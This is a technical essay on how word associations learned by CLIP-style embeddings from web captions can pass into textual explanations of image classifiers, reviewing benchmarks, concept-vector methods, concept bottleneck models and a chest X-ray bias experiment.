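Suppose the dog has a cosine of 0.25 with "cuddly", the dog and the wolf have a cosine of 0.95 with each other, and whatever distinguishes wolves from dogs is unrelated to cuddliness, so that $e \cdot v = 0$. The wolf's cosine with "cuddly" is then $0.95 \times 0.25 = 0.2375$. At a temperature of 0.01, the ideal value would be 0.213, since the logarithms in the table differ by 3.7. The wolf's score corresponds to a ratio of about 5.7, more than ten times the true one, so "cuddly" would outrank a visible feature of wolves with a ratio of 5.

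Training works against this to some extent. A ratio of 5.7 implies about eleven cuddly wolves in the corpus, but there is only one, so the loss falls if $e \cdot v$ becomes negative. However, this correction depends on a shortfall of about ten pairs in a million, and none of the experiments below measures how far real encoders make it for wolves.

Girrbach and colleagues point out that bias can also spread between words that often occur together. If captions of wolves contain "pup", and captions with "pup" often contain "cuddly", the text encoder may associate wolves with "cuddly" even if no caption of a wolf contains that word. They leave this indirect effect for future work.

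### Testing the link between counts and scores

Girrbach and colleagues tested the direct effect, using gender. They ran a person detector over LAION-400M and kept about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to judge. They then trained a classifier to label perceived gender, which reached 97.2% accuracy on test images. For each of 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they selected the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and computed the share that showed women.

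They compared this share with a score from CLIP models trained on the same data. For a word $c$, let $m_F$ be its average cosine similarity with a set $F$ of pictures of women, $m_M$ its average with a set $M$ of pictures of men, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its similarities with all these pictures. The score is

$$d(c) = \frac{m_F - m_M}{\sigma}.$$

A positive value means the word is closer to pictures of women. A straight-line fit from the counts explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in this score, depending on which pictures the team used for $F$ and $M$. The fit was best with pictures from LAION-400M itself, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

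This evidence is the most relevant to explanations because it compares the embeddings of words with those of pictures, as the explanation methods do. It is still a correlation, and to show that the captions cause the bias, one would have to change them and retrain CLIP. The counts also predicted the scores less well for another list, of 356 words. Girrbach and colleagues think this is because that list has more general words, such as adjectives, which often occur in captions that aren't about people. A count of animal captions may also predict the scores of "cuddly" and "friendly" less well, because both are adjectives and people use "cuddly" for blankets too.

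In the audit, "Pets/dolls" is among the themes most strongly tied to women whom the classifier labelled as East Asian, which is relevant to the doll that CLIP associated with people in kimonos. But a vision-language model wrote the descriptions used in this part of the analysis, so the theme's link to these women may come from that model rather than from the web captions.

### Which descriptions CLIP prefers

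*If CLIP Could Talk* tunes a language model, Mistral-7B, by rewarding it for descriptions of a class that have a high average cosine similarity with pictures of that class. A penalty for straying from the model's original way of writing keeps the descriptions readable. The study applied this method to seven CLIP-style models on six sets of images, and analysed the 33 of 42 runs in which the new descriptions classified images better than 80 generic templates did. ChatGPT then labelled descriptions as spurious if they added no knowledge about the class, such as "Click to enlarge photo of…". It labelled the rest as either visual or, like a statement of where a bird lives, non-visual. Its labels matched human judgement in 86–88% of checks.

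For CLIP on Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, 49% of the descriptions were informative and 33% of those contained anything visual, so about one description in six was both. On Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, about one in three was both. CLIP also classified more Stanford Dogs images correctly with the non-visual descriptions (60.6%) than with the generic templates (59.6%) or the visual descriptions (55.8%).

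That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because CLIP averages over all the descriptions of a breed and the visual set contains far fewer, which could lower its accuracy. Two other models, ALIGN and CLIPA, did better on the same dogs with visual descriptions than with non-visual ones. Mistral, the language model, may also write encyclopaedia sentences about breeds whether or not CLIP favours them. But the penalty doesn't explain the spurious descriptions, since weakening it on two of the image sets usually made the descriptions less informative.

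The descriptions of the Chihuahua come closest to the cuddly dog. With CLIP's rewards, the language model described only a small dog with a short, smooth coat. With SigLIP's rewards, it called Chihuahuas "tireless, gentle and loyal" after 200 batches. After 600, it wrote about "my Chihuahua dog, Ginger", who was sure to win everyone's love, and later about a dog named Huey who had died. Dog owners write this way, which suggests that SigLIP's training captions contained plenty of similar writing. However, this evidence comes from one breed and one training run, and the same affection didn't appear with CLIP. A list of words for dogs could therefore change with the reference embedding, even if the classifier being explained stayed the same.

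The study tested one such pattern by adding "Click to enlarge." to the usual template. This raised SigLIP's accuracy on Stanford Dogs from 77.2% to 78.2% but slightly lowered CLIP's. The phrase suits any picture, so it probably helps by making the prompt more like SigLIP's training captions. All the descriptions also concern a named class, so they show what kind of text fits once the breed is known, but not whether "loyal" alone would match a dog better than "short muzzle".

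### Backgrounds

Much of the other evidence comes from backgrounds, which are easier to test because they are visible. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test set called CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife. They labelled each photograph's background by hand and, for each of 45 animal classes, compared a background on which CLIP does well with one on which it does badly. This gave them 7,174 "easy" and 5,926 "hard" photographs. Accuracy fell from 97.6% on snow to 70.9% on grass for polar bears, and from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees for vultures.

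Those figures come from the CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used to choose the classes and backgrounds, so they overstate the typical effect. Over all classes, that model lost 30.2 points. A model of the same design that OpenAI trained on other data lost 23.5, so the effect isn't limited to one model. Classifiers trained on ImageNet mostly lost less; a ResNet-50, for example, lost 15.4 points. But they had learned exactly these classes from labelled photographs, and nobody chose the backgrounds to expose their weaknesses.

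The ResNet-50's loss matters for explanations, because it means that the explained classifier and the reference embedding can both depend on the background.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, object that a loss of accuracy doesn't show that the background caused the errors. The hard photographs may also show the animal in another pose or from further away. To find the cause of each error, they developed a method called cluster-based concept importance. It groups the patches of an image by the similarity of CLIP's internal vectors for them, then blocks the model's attention to one group at a time. If $s$ is the original cosine between image and text and $s_k$ the cosine with group $k$ blocked, the importance of the group is

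$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}.$$

The result is a map of the regions that support the predicted class. An error counts as background-driven if the map overlaps mainly with the background. The maps did better than those of earlier methods in a test that replaces the most important pixels with noise and measures how quickly accuracy falls.

On CounterAnimal, a mid-sized CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones. They therefore affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, an increase that accounts for only about a tenth of the drop in accuracy. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

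This is a serious criticism, but the method probably undercounts the effect of backgrounds. Suppose a model relies partly on snow to classify a white bear as a polar bear. If the bear is on grass, the model may predict another kind of bear, and the map for that wrong prediction will highlight the bear. The method then records a confusion between similar animals, even though the missing snow led to the error.

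Agarwal and colleagues also built a test set, COVAR, that changes the background while keeping the object the same. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds. They also varied size, viewpoint, orientation and other properties, for a total of 396,000 images. Changing only the background lowered accuracy by 23.8 points on average, but the drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The share of errors driven by the background rose to 15.6%. Flaws in the edited images, rather than the unfamiliar backgrounds, may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

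The background's share of the errors roughly doubled for most of the 18 CLIP variants when the animal was smaller, probably because a smaller animal gives the model less visual information. An explanation based on images of small or distant animals may therefore contain more words for scenery.

Both benchmarks test how well class names match pictures. They show that the text "polar bear" matches a picture of a polar bear better when there is snow in it, so "snow" will probably score high for polar bears too. They don't test "cuddly" or "friendly", which don't correspond to a region of the picture that one could block or replace.

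### Larger models and cleaner data

The benchmarks share several models, so their findings on model size and data can be compared. In the names below, B, L, H and bigG indicate model size, from smallest to largest, and the number is the patch width in pixels. DataComp and DFN are web datasets that researchers filtered strictly for quality.

| Model | Training data | Loss of accuracy on CounterAnimal (points) | Background-driven share of errors on COVAR, new backgrounds (%) |
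|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | OpenAI | 23.5 | 14.0 |
| B/32 | DataComp | 22.2 | 23.6 |
| L/14 | OpenAI | 15.1 | 17.1 |
| L/14 | LAION-2B | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| L/14 | DataComp | 9.4 | 15.7 |
| L/14 | DFN | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| H/14 | LAION-2B | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 10.6 | 17.8 |

Among the three models trained on LAION-2B, the larger ones lose less accuracy on CounterAnimal, and Wang and colleagues report that size still helps after they allow for overall accuracy. Size has no such benefit on COVAR, where each of the three models makes background-driven errors on between 6.5% and 6.8% of all images with new backgrounds. The larger models may mainly be better at telling similar animals apart.

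Filtered data clearly help the L/14 models on CounterAnimal. Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that curated data reduce reliance on the background, but their results support this only weakly. The advantage is one or two points for L/14, and the B/32 model trained on DataComp does much worse than OpenAI's, though it also used a slightly higher image resolution. Adding more data of the same kind did little on CounterAnimal, where going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the L/14 model's loss from 17.6 to 16.0 points.

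The derivation suggests that scale will do little to weaken a word's associations. A larger model trained on more captions can match the ratio in the corpus more closely, but if "cuddly" occurs with dogs twenty times as often as it would by chance, a closer match preserves the association. Scale could help more with wolves, because that error comes from the encoder's failure to separate them from dogs. Filtering changes the ratio only if it removes pairs of dog pictures and "cuddly" captions more often than other pairs, and a filter that selects captions for how well they fit their pictures is unlikely to do that.

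Kamath and colleagues found that scale did little for most of the relations that captions omit. Across 32 CLIP-style models, more data and larger encoders did not improve performance on spatial and temporal relations and improved it very little on negation. Captions written by language models leave out the same things, because those models learned from human text.

Different instructions did change the captions. When Kamath and colleagues gave people COCO's original instructions for 100 photographs, 2 of the captions contained a negation. With instructions that asked for negations, counts, positions and events before or after the picture, 52 did. The team couldn't afford to train a model from scratch on such captions. In a smaller test, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on two sets of about 26,000 examples. Raising the share of examples that involve counting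 from 7% to 39% increased its counting accuracy from 50.7% to 54.4%.

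## How an association passes into the explanation of another classifier

A classifier trained on labelled photographs has never processed a caption, so if a word appears in its explanation because of how people write captions, the explanation method introduced it. Every such method must link the classifier's features to words, and how it does this determines which associations can enter the explanation.

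### From the classifier's features to CLIP

Text-to-Concept is the simplest case. Moayeri and colleagues run ImageNet's training photographs through both the classifier and CLIP's image encoder. This gives two vectors for each photograph $x$: the classifier's features $f(x)$ and CLIP's embedding $c(x)$. They then fit the alignment map $h(z) = W^\top z + b$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\lVert W^\top f(x) + b - c(x)\rVert^2 .$$

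The fit uses no text. To explain an image $x$, the method embeds each candidate phrase with CLIP's text encoder and scores the phrase by the cosine similarity between its embedding and $h(f(x))$.

CLIP's associations enter the explanation through the phrase's embedding. The embedding of "pet" is the same for every classifier and reflects whatever the encoder learned about pets from web captions. If CLIP places "pet" close to pictures of dogs, a classifier that recognises dogs will get a high score for "pet" even if it has no feature for collars or sofas.

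The fit can add its own error, because least squares predicts CLIP's embedding from whatever features the classifier has. Suppose one direction in CLIP's space stands for "indoors", and the classifier has a feature for dogs but none for rooms. If 60% of the fitting images with dogs were taken indoors, and 20% of those without dogs, the best prediction of "indoors" is 0.6 for any image with a dog and 0.2 for any other. A dog in a forest then gets 0.6. This error comes from the fitting images, so even perfect captions would not prevent it.

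The linear map can't create a distinction between images that the classifier's features lack. Moayeri and colleagues tested the map by having classifiers recognise new categories from their names alone. Most of the networks trained on ImageNet did only slightly better than chance on digits, probably because digits help little in telling ImageNet's classes apart. On colours, most of them beat the CLIP model whose text encoder embedded the names, so their own features must have contributed the information. But a phrase close to CLIP's average image embedding can still rank high for every image.

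Text-to-Concept also ignores the classifier's final layer, which turns features into class scores. So its explanation may name something that is encoded in the features but has no weight in the decision, such as a cushion next to a cat. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* criticizes the method for giving *cushions* as the explanation for a cat.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, tested the phrases that Text-to-Concept ranks first. For 1,000 ImageNet images and five classifiers, they moved the features slightly towards the top phrase and checked whether the score of the predicted class fell. It fell in 35% to 49% of cases, depending on the classifier. With phrases picked at random from the same lists, it fell in 62% to 86%. Text-to-Concept therefore does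 much better than chance, but moving towards its top phrase still often lowers the score. For a bee eater, a brightly coloured bird, the older methods in the comparison gave phrases such as "distinctive chirping sound", which a photograph cannot show.

A fall in the score is good evidence against a phrase, but a rise is weaker evidence for it because Yamauchi and colleagues also get the direction "towards the phrase" from CLIP. A word can therefore pass their test through an association in CLIP.

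Moayeri and colleagues applied their map to the final layer in one experiment. They mapped each class's weights into CLIP's space and used GPT-2, a language model, to complete "Image of a" with one word that fitted the mapped weights. For three classifiers, crowdworkers judged the word relevant to photographs of the class in 92% to 95% of cases. These judgments measure how plausible the words are, so crowdworkers would also have accepted "pet" for photographs of beagles.

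They also discuss fitting the map to class decisions instead of embeddings, which might keep it more faithful to the classifier. When they fitted it to ImageNet's labels, accuracy rose by about 5% on tasks related to ImageNet but fell by about 11% on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures and colours. So a map that follows the classes more closely can be worse at translating the properties an explanation needs.

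### From text to the classifier's features

The map can also run from CLIP to the classifier. Moayeri and colleagues found this less effective, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer entries than most classifiers' feature vectors. TextCAVs still uses this direction because it places the concept vector in the classifier's own feature space, where the class weights can be applied to it directly.

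Nicolson and colleagues train two linear maps, $h$ from CLIP to the classifier and $g$ back again. Let $I_\Phi$ be the classifier's features for a set of images, $I_\Psi$ the CLIP embeddings of the same images, and $T_\Psi$ the CLIP embeddings of a set of texts. The reconstruction loss compares the converted image vectors with the real ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mse}} = \lVert h(I_\Psi) - I_\Phi \rVert^2 + \lVert g(I_\Phi) - I_\Psi \rVert^2 .$$

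There is no such comparison for texts, because the classifier has no features for a text. Texts appear only in the cycle loss, which penalises whatever a vector loses on a round trip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \lVert h(g(I_\Phi)) - I_\Phi \rVert + \lVert g(h(I_\Psi)) - I_\Psi \rVert + \lVert g(h(T_\Psi)) - T_\Psi \rVert .$$

The last term matters most for leaks. It is small only if the text embedding stays nearly the same after being converted into the classifier's features and back. If CLIP's embedding of "pet" contains an association with dog bodies, losing that association in the conversion raises the loss. The term therefore helps preserve spurious associations as much as sound ones, and neither loss measures whether the classifier itself links pets with dog bodies.

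The concept vector for a phrase with text embedding $t$ is $h(t)$. Its score for class $k$ is the same directional derivative as for concept vectors built from example images. Nicolson and colleagues always work at the last layer before the class scores, where the derivative is simply the dot product of the class weights $w_k$ with $h(t)$ and does not depend on the image. Writing $h(t) = At + b$ gives

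$$S_k(t) = w_k \cdot h(t) = (A^\top w_k)\cdot t + w_k \cdot b .$$

The second term is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect their order. The classifier affects the ranking only through the vector $A^\top w_k$ in CLIP's space. The explanation lists the phrases whose embeddings point closest to that vector's direction (longer embeddings also count for more), and given the vector, CLIP alone determines which phrases those are.

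### A leak in three features

Suppose a classifier has three features: body shape, pet surroundings (such as sofas and collars) and coat. Its weights for the class "husky" are $(2, 0, 1)$, so it relies on body shape and coat and ignores the surroundings.

Captions that mention pets usually accompany pictures of dogs, so the vector for "pet" points partly towards dog bodies. Let this vector be $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and the vector for "thick coat" be $(0, 0, 1)$, both of length 1.

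| Phrase | From body shape | From pet surroundings | From coat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pet" | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 × 0.6 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1.6 |
| "thick coat" | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.0 |

"Pet" ranks above a cue that the classifier uses, although the classifier gives pet surroundings zero weight. Removing every sofa and collar would not change the husky score.

The arithmetic and the derivative are correct, since a step along $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ raises the husky score by 1.6 per unit. The mistake is calling that direction "pet". A better alignment map wouldn't help, because the vector would still point towards dog bodies after a perfect conversion. "Pet" would also still rank above "thick coat" with a weaker association, as long as its entry for body shape stayed above 0.5.

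### The difference between two prompts

*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) proposed CounTEX, which estimates how much of each concept would have to be added to or removed from an image for the classifier to predict a different class. CounTEX derives each concept vector from a pair of prompts. For "striped", it subtracts the text embedding of "A photo of object" from that of "A photo of striped object" and scales the difference to length 1.

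The subtraction removes what the two prompts share, such as the fact that both describe a photograph, but not the associations of the added word. If adding "pet" to a prompt moves the embedding towards dogs, that movement is part of the difference. CounTEX subtracts the same neutral embedding for every concept in a category. When the score is a dot product, as in the husky example, this lowers all their scores by the same amount, so only the rescaling afterwards can change their order.

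The rest of the method moves the image back and forth between the two spaces. A small neural network $p$ converts the classifier's features $f(x)$ into a CLIP embedding, CounTEX adds a weighted sum of the concept vectors $v_i$, and a second network $q$ converts the result back into the classifier's features. The remaining layers, $f_{\text{top}}$, then make the new prediction:

$$\hat{y} = f_{\text{top}}\Big(q\big(p(f(x)) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i v_i\big)\Big).$$

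CounTEX adjusts the weights $w_i$ until the classifier predicts the target class, and these weights are the explanation. Two penalties keep the change small and push most weights towards zero.

This has an advantage over comparing embeddings because it includes the real classifier in the calculation. But the penalties can make a leak worse. In the husky example, one unit of "pet" raises the class score as much as 1.6 units of "thick coat", so a method that searches for the smallest change will favor "pet". The true cue may then drop out of the explanation.

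Kim, Oh and colleagues argue that CLIP reduces the problem. When concept vectors are built from example images, the photographs collected for "green" tend to show grass. An earlier method that used such photographs explained a green Granny Smith apple partly by "grass", although there was no grass in the picture. CounTEX gave "green". The researchers attribute the improvement to CLIP's very large training set. But CLIP's text vectors also mix things that go together in captions, and a larger corpus reproduces those links more exactly. The apple example shows that CLIP separates "green" from "grass" better than a few dozen photographs do, but it is little evidence about words such as "pet".

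CounTEX's explanations are stable, in that rewording its prompts hardly changed its ranking of concepts. By comparison, concept vectors made from two random sets of 30 images for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of only 0.73. But a spurious association that leaked into the explanations from the image-text embedding would be just as stable, since it would come in with every wording.

CounTEX's main accuracy test can't detect a leak either. It uses two datasets that list attributes for each class, such as stripes for zebras. An explanation of how to change a prediction from zebra to polar bear should add the attributes that only polar bears have and remove those that only zebras have. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, CounTEX scored between 0.73 and 0.81 for three classifiers, and the image-based method scored between 0.58 and 0.71. But the correct answers are based on the animals'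 attributes, regardless of which cues the classifier uses. A faithful explanation of a classifier that relied on odd cues would therefore score badly, while a list of facts about zebras and polar bears would score well without any access to the classifier.

One CounTEX example does test the classifier. The classifier had labelled a hippopotamus as a rhinoceros, and CounTEX's explanation was that the picture needed more "water" and less "field". When the researchers edited the background to show water, the prediction changed to hippopotamus. This is the right kind of check, but it covers only one image, and the classifier was a linear layer on top of CLIP's own image encoder, so CLIP's associations with water were also the classifier's.

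### A text encoder trained on text alone

Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, avoid CLIP for most of the process. Each of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 classes has a name and a weight vector in the final layer, and they use these pairs as training data. For each class, they embed a phrase such as "an image of a tench" (a freshwater fish) with a text encoder, and they train a small network to convert the embedding into the class's weight vector. After about ten seconds of training, the network can convert any text. A language model then writes a sentence, word by word, whose converted vector has a high cosine similarity with the features of the image.

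The text encoder was trained only on text. (*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* describes it as CLIP's, but Sammani and Deligiannis expressly exclude encoders that were also trained on images.) The method uses CLIP in its last step, to select the one of 20 generated sentences that best matches the image. CLIP can therefore score a sentence about a "friendly" dog above one about its ears, but only if the language model has generated both.

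This does not remove borrowed associations, because a text encoder has many of its own. Sammani and Deligiannis give the example of a picture of a pill bottle with jars in the background, where the explanation mentions "caffeine" and a teaspoon of garlic powder. They think this is probably because these words lie close to "jars" in the embedding space. If they are right, the spurious association in the image classifier's explanation came from an embedding trained without images.

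Words are also less constrained in this method than in the others. The network is trained on 1,000 class names and no adjectives, so its output for "cuddly" depends on where the text encoder places that word among the names, which may be near "teddy bear", an ImageNet class. Even for class names, its predictions are often wrong. When Sammani and Deligiannis left 100 classes out of the training and used the predicted weights for them, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 33% of the images from those classes, choosing among all 1,000. They call the problem ill-posed.

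They therefore interpret some of their results too confidently. An explanation for a jellyfish contained the word "glow", and when they looked at ImageNet's jellyfish photographs, most did show glowing animals. They conclude that the ResNet-50 had learned glowing as a shortcut. It could have learned this from the photographs, but "glow" is also likely to appear near "jellyfish" in ordinary text. For another classifier, the top concept for a tench was "10 legs", which they attribute to how the network divides the fish's fins into patches. A bad conversion from text to weights would explain it at least as well.

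The evaluation also uses CLIP to measure how well a text matches an image. The method's sentences for the ResNet-50 score 30.6, against 28.5 for the best method trained on human explanations. Some of that lead comes from selection, because the method had already used CLIP to pick each sentence as the best of 20.

### Species names where one would expect cues

For their ImageNet experiment, Nicolson and colleagues asked a language model to list things commonly seen around each class, its visual parts, and broader categories it belongs to, and used these as candidate concepts. For the three animals whose results they print, the top concepts are all names of animals or groups of animals. They include "gannet", "seagull" and "petrel" for the albatross, and "howler monkey", "macaque" and "gibbon" for the orangutan. None is a body part, fur colour or habitat, although the prompts had asked for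 parts and surroundings.

This is unsurprising given the formula for the score. If $A^\top w_k$ lies near CLIP's embedding of "albatross", the phrases closest to it will be the names of similar birds. The list confirms that the classifier's weights for "albatross" map to somewhere near that embedding, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the classifier relies on the wings, the bill or the water.

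Moving the features towards some of these words may even make the classifier less likely to predict "orangutan". Gibbons, gorillas and macaques are ImageNet classes too, so a step towards "gorilla" may raise the orangutan score a little and the gorilla score a lot. The derivative of the orangutan score alone doesn't measure the change in the gorilla score. Yamauchi and colleagues measured the predicted class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class, though for Text-to-Concept's phrases. For three of their five classifiers, moving the features towards the top three phrases reduced that lead on average.

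The list for "cellphone" contains "bluetooth", a radio standard that isn't visible in a photograph. The word could stand for a headset, which is visible and often lies near a phone. It could equally be there because people who write about phones also write about Bluetooth. The list doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The planted bias in chest X-rays

The chest X-ray experiment is more informative because the team knew part of the right answer. Nicolson and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise several conditions, including atelectasis (a collapsed lung). They then trained a second classifier on the same data without the patients who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a breathing tube or a pacemaker. Every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device, so the second classifier could learn to predict atelectasis from the presence of a device.

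The biased classifier learned the bias in its training data, and its test results show this without any explanation method. On ordinary test images, it ranked a patient with atelectasis above one without it 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the standard classifier. On a test set with the same bias as its training data, it did so 81% of the time.

To produce the explanations, Nicolson and colleagues ranked their 5,000 report sentences with TextCAVs, using BiomedCLIP as the reference embedding, and labelled the top 50 for each class by hand.

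| Top 50 sentences for atelectasis | Standard classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| About support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Related to atelectasis | 28 | 2 |

The biased classifier's five highest sentences were all about devices. An auditor who saw that list would be right to suspect the classifier.

The 13 sentences for the standard classifier are harder to interpret because it may also be using devices, though less. Hospitals put tubes into very sick people, who often have collapsed lungs, so the unaltered data probably contain a weaker form of the same shortcut.

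The number could also reflect how many of the candidate sentences mention devices. Radiologists often mention tubes and wires. If a quarter of the 5,000 sentences were about devices, a random selection of 50 would contain about 12 or 13 of them. Nicolson and colleagues don't report the share, so we can't tell how 13 compares with chance.

The sentences about tubes may instead come from BiomedCLIP's own associations. If texts about collapsed lungs often mention tubes, its embeddings of the two will be close, and sentences about tubes will rank high even for a classifier that uses only the lung. Some sentences also mention both a device and the disease. One of the standard classifier's top five describes the placement of a catheter and then mentions atelectasis at the base of the right lung. It may rank high only because it names the disease, yet a reader could count it as evidence that the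 classifier relies on devices.

Nicolson and colleagues name three sources of odd sentences. One of them, noise in the gradient, seems unlikely in this experiment. Gradients are noisy when they change erratically from one image to the next, but the gradient at the last layer is the class weights, which are the same for every image. The remaining possible sources are the classifier, the map and BiomedCLIP's own associations.

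A sentence about a feeding tube ranked high for the standard classifier, and a sentence that begins with the same words was among the top five for the biased one. Anyone who read only these two sentences would have come to the same conclusion about both classifiers.

### What a recovered bias proves

The increase from 13 to 44 is still strong evidence that these explanations carry information about the classifier. BiomedCLIP and the 5,000 sentences were the same in both cases, so fixed associations in the embedding can't account for the difference. The team fitted the map to each classifier separately, which could shift a few sentences but is very unlikely to shift 31, all in the direction of the planted bias.

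The 2024 competition in which Nicolson used TextCAVs to identify all four secret faults supports the same conclusion. Each fault had a trigger, an object that made the classifier predict an unrelated class. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the triggers as a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag". The triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of images. CLIP can hardly have learned from web captions to connect chairs with salmon, so these words must have come from the classifier.

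Nicolson could compare two classifiers, though. In the automated version of the method, he ranked each concept by how much more sensitive the altered classifier was to it than an ordinary ImageNet classifier was, so whatever CLIP adds to both scores largely cancels. The count of 44 device sentences is likewise informative mainly because it can be compared with the count of 13. Someone auditing a hospital's only classifier has no unbiased version to compare it with.

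The triggers were also unusually easy to tell apart from CLIP's associations because the organisers had made them absurd. Real shortcuts come from things that do occur together, such as wolves and snow or collapsed lungs and tubes, and the same pairs appear in captions and reports. The reference embedding is therefore likely to supply the word for a natural shortcut whether or not the classifier relies on it. The X-ray experiment, which left 13 sentences unexplained, is closer to this situation than the competition is.

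Even a correct comparison with a single word can mislead. Suppose someone retrains the husky classifier on photographs taken in living rooms, and its weights change from $(2, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$ because it now uses pet surroundings. The score of "pet" rises from 1.6 to $2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 2.2$. If retraining had instead made the classifier rely more on body shape, with weights of $(2.75, 0, 1)$, "pet" would also score $2.75 \times 0.8 = 2.2$. "Thick coat" scores 1.0 in both cases. The two explanations are therefore identical, but removing a sofa from a photograph would change only the first classifier's score.

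## Classifiers whose concepts are scored by CLIP

A concept bottleneck model predicts the class from the scores of named concepts, so it can have a part called "pet", unlike an ordinary husky classifier. If the scores come from CLIP, CLIP's associations become part of the classifier. An explanation that lists "pet" can then correctly describe how the model reached its prediction and still mislead people about what the photograph shows.

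### How label-free models work

Label-free concept bottleneck models replace human concept labels with the output of two other models. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe the usual steps. A language model receives the class names and lists phrases that should help to recognise each class, such as "a long beak" for a bird. CLIP then measures how well each phrase matches each training image. With image encoder $E_I$ and text encoder $E_T$, the score of phrase $t_j$ for image $x$ is

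$$c_j(x) = \cos\big(E_I(x), E_T(t_j)\big).$$

Finally, a linear layer learns to predict the class from these scores. The score of class $k$ is

$$z_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j w_{k,j}\, c_j(x),$$

and the model predicts the class with the highest score. A penalty during training pushes most of the weights $w_{k,j}$ to zero, so only a few phrases matter to each class. The explanation of a prediction lists the phrases with the largest products $w_{k,j}\, c_j(x)$.

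Some models, such as Language in a Bottle (LaBo), run CLIP on every new image and pass its scores to the linear layer. Others, such as the label-free concept bottleneck model (LF-CBM), use CLIP only during training. LF-CBM trains a separate image network to reproduce CLIP's scores, then uses that network to score new images.

The bottleneck reduces accuracy somewhat. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports that LF-CBM classified 75.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80.2% for a linear layer on the features of the same mid-sized CLIP model.

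### A real score with the wrong name

Suppose CLIP's image embedding had only two entries, one for a dog's body and one for pet surroundings, and the vector for "pet" were $(0.8, 0.6)$. For simplicity, let the concept score be the dot product of the image embedding and the "pet" vector. In the linear layer, "pet" has a weight of 2 for the class "husky".

| Image | Dog body | Pet surroundings | Score of "pet" | Contribution to "husky" |
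|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on a sofa | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Husky in the snow | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Empty sofa with a dog lead | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

For the husky in the snow, the explanation lists "pet" with a contribution of 1.6. This is correct, because deleting the "pet" score would lower the husky score by exactly 1.6. The association is part of the classifier being explained here, so it isn't a leak. But the claim that the "pet" score detects pets is false. Most of the score comes from the dog's body, and it stays high when nothing in the picture suggests an owner.

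The wrong name can mislead users who correct the scores by hand. A user who sees no sign of an owner in the snow might set "pet" to zero. This would also remove the evidence from the dog's body, and the model might stop predicting "husky".

In LF-CBM, the error is in the weights of the new network, which learns to give the husky in the snow a "pet" score of 0.8 because CLIP did. Repairing CLIP afterwards would not correct that score until the network is retrained. The network can also add its own errors. If every dog in its training photographs wears a collar, the network can reproduce CLIP's scores by detecting collars, and it will then score a dog without a collar too low.

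A classifier can work well even when its concepts are meaningless. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, described each ImageNet photograph by its CLIP similarity to 1,024 texts and trained a linear layer on these similarities. Accuracy was 71.1% when the texts were real attributes and still 65.4% when they were random strings. The random strings worked because similarities to enough arbitrary texts preserve much of the information in the image embedding. One could correctly calculate which strings contributed most to a prediction, even though the strings mean nothing. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that concept scores measure what their names suggest.

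### When CLIP is the classifier

When CLIP itself classifies the images, an association in CLIP may be what an explanation should report. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes EZPC, a method for explaining these classifications. For a picture that CLIP labels "sea", EZPC's ten strongest concepts include "a beach", "reefs" and "a hammock", although no hammock is visible. "A hammock" belongs in the explanation if CLIP matches the picture with "sea" partly through something it associates with hammocks.

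EZPC divides CLIP's similarity score among named concepts. Let $v$ be the embedding of the image and $u_k$ the embedding of the name of class $k$, both of length 1. EZPC learns a matrix $A$ with one column $a_j$ for each concept and replaces CLIP's score $v \cdot u_k$ with

$$\sum_j (v \cdot a_j)(u_k \cdot a_j).$$

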